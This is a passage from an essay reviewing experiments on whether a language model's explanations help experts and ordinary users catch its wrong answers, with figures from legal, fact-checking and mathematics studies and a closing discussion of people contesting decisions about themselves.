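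An employee who thinks the absence rule is unfair could therefore ask the employer to justify it, perhaps with colleagues or through a union.

### Experts checking a model's answers

Experiments give little evidence that people who see an explanation can find the mistake in it, even when they are specialists. The argument so far has relied on the assumption that they can.

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, recruited people who work in legal functions. The participants had seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a non-disclosure agreement, and could use a language model's prediction. Each version of the task had 35 to 40 participants, who each judged up to six statements.

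| What participants received | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| The same, with a role to play and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same, with feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with important words highlighted | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Feedback and similar training examples instead of highlights | 86.3% | 15.4% |

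The last two rows are weak evidence that explanations made experts worse at catching errors. The figure was just as low in the second row, where there were no explanations, and the model was usually right, so each percentage in the last column probably rests on few cases. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors. In a follow-up study of answers marked as wrong, one of the researchers re-examined 29 cases and changed the official answer in 11.

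The safer conclusion is that neither kind of explanation helped. The model is also old and small by today's standards, and highlighted words are much less informative than a chain of premises. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose contracts partly because someone might need the answers. They rejected CommonsenseQA for such studies because people don't need a program to answer questions like what a waiter does at the end of a meal.

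### Ordinary users checking a model's answers

More recent studies have tested people without special expertise. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions of fact, each with an answer from an invented AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer had an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

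When a correct answer had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained such a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so other differences between the questions may partly explain the result. Still, the Brazil example shows that a useful explanation might include figures that a reader can check against the conclusion.

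Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the sources easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third no real explanation. The three groups, in that order, used the wrong verdicts in 39.5%, 32.1% and 35.5% of cases, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

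Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% without an explanation and 55% or 57% with one. An explanation may therefore replace some of the checking it is supposed to support. Warren and colleagues credit access to evidence with helping people judge the system. This is plausible, but every group had that access, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped.

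In mathematics, a reader can check the reasoning without consulting a source. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a language model's answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the reasoning may have made no difference.

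Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges to compare explanations from many systems. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that accepts every answer scores 90% on a system that is right 90% of the time. They instead averaged the judges' accuracy over four groups of answers, sorted by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the explanation. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50% on this measure.

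On this measure, more accurate systems tended to do worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. One cause may be training on human preferences, which can make all answers more fluent, including the bad ones. At one stage of such training, the judges' success at catching one model's hard-to-spot errors fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Rewording explanations or adding statements of confidence did not reliably help. Outside information did help, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or an independent fact check.

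Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found that this helped users anticipate errors but did not improve the combined accuracy of user and model.

### People affected by a decision

None of these experiments involved people contesting a decision about themselves. The participants were checking claims about windmills, contracts or mathematics, with only their fee at stake. Even the moderation experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, which concerned appeals, measured how people felt about the process, not whether they found the mistake.

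The employee might do better than these participants because she already knows the facts of her own case. But she wants the program to be wrong, so she may dispute lines that are true. An experiment on people like her would have to count both the errors they find and the correct decisions they persuade a reviewer to change.
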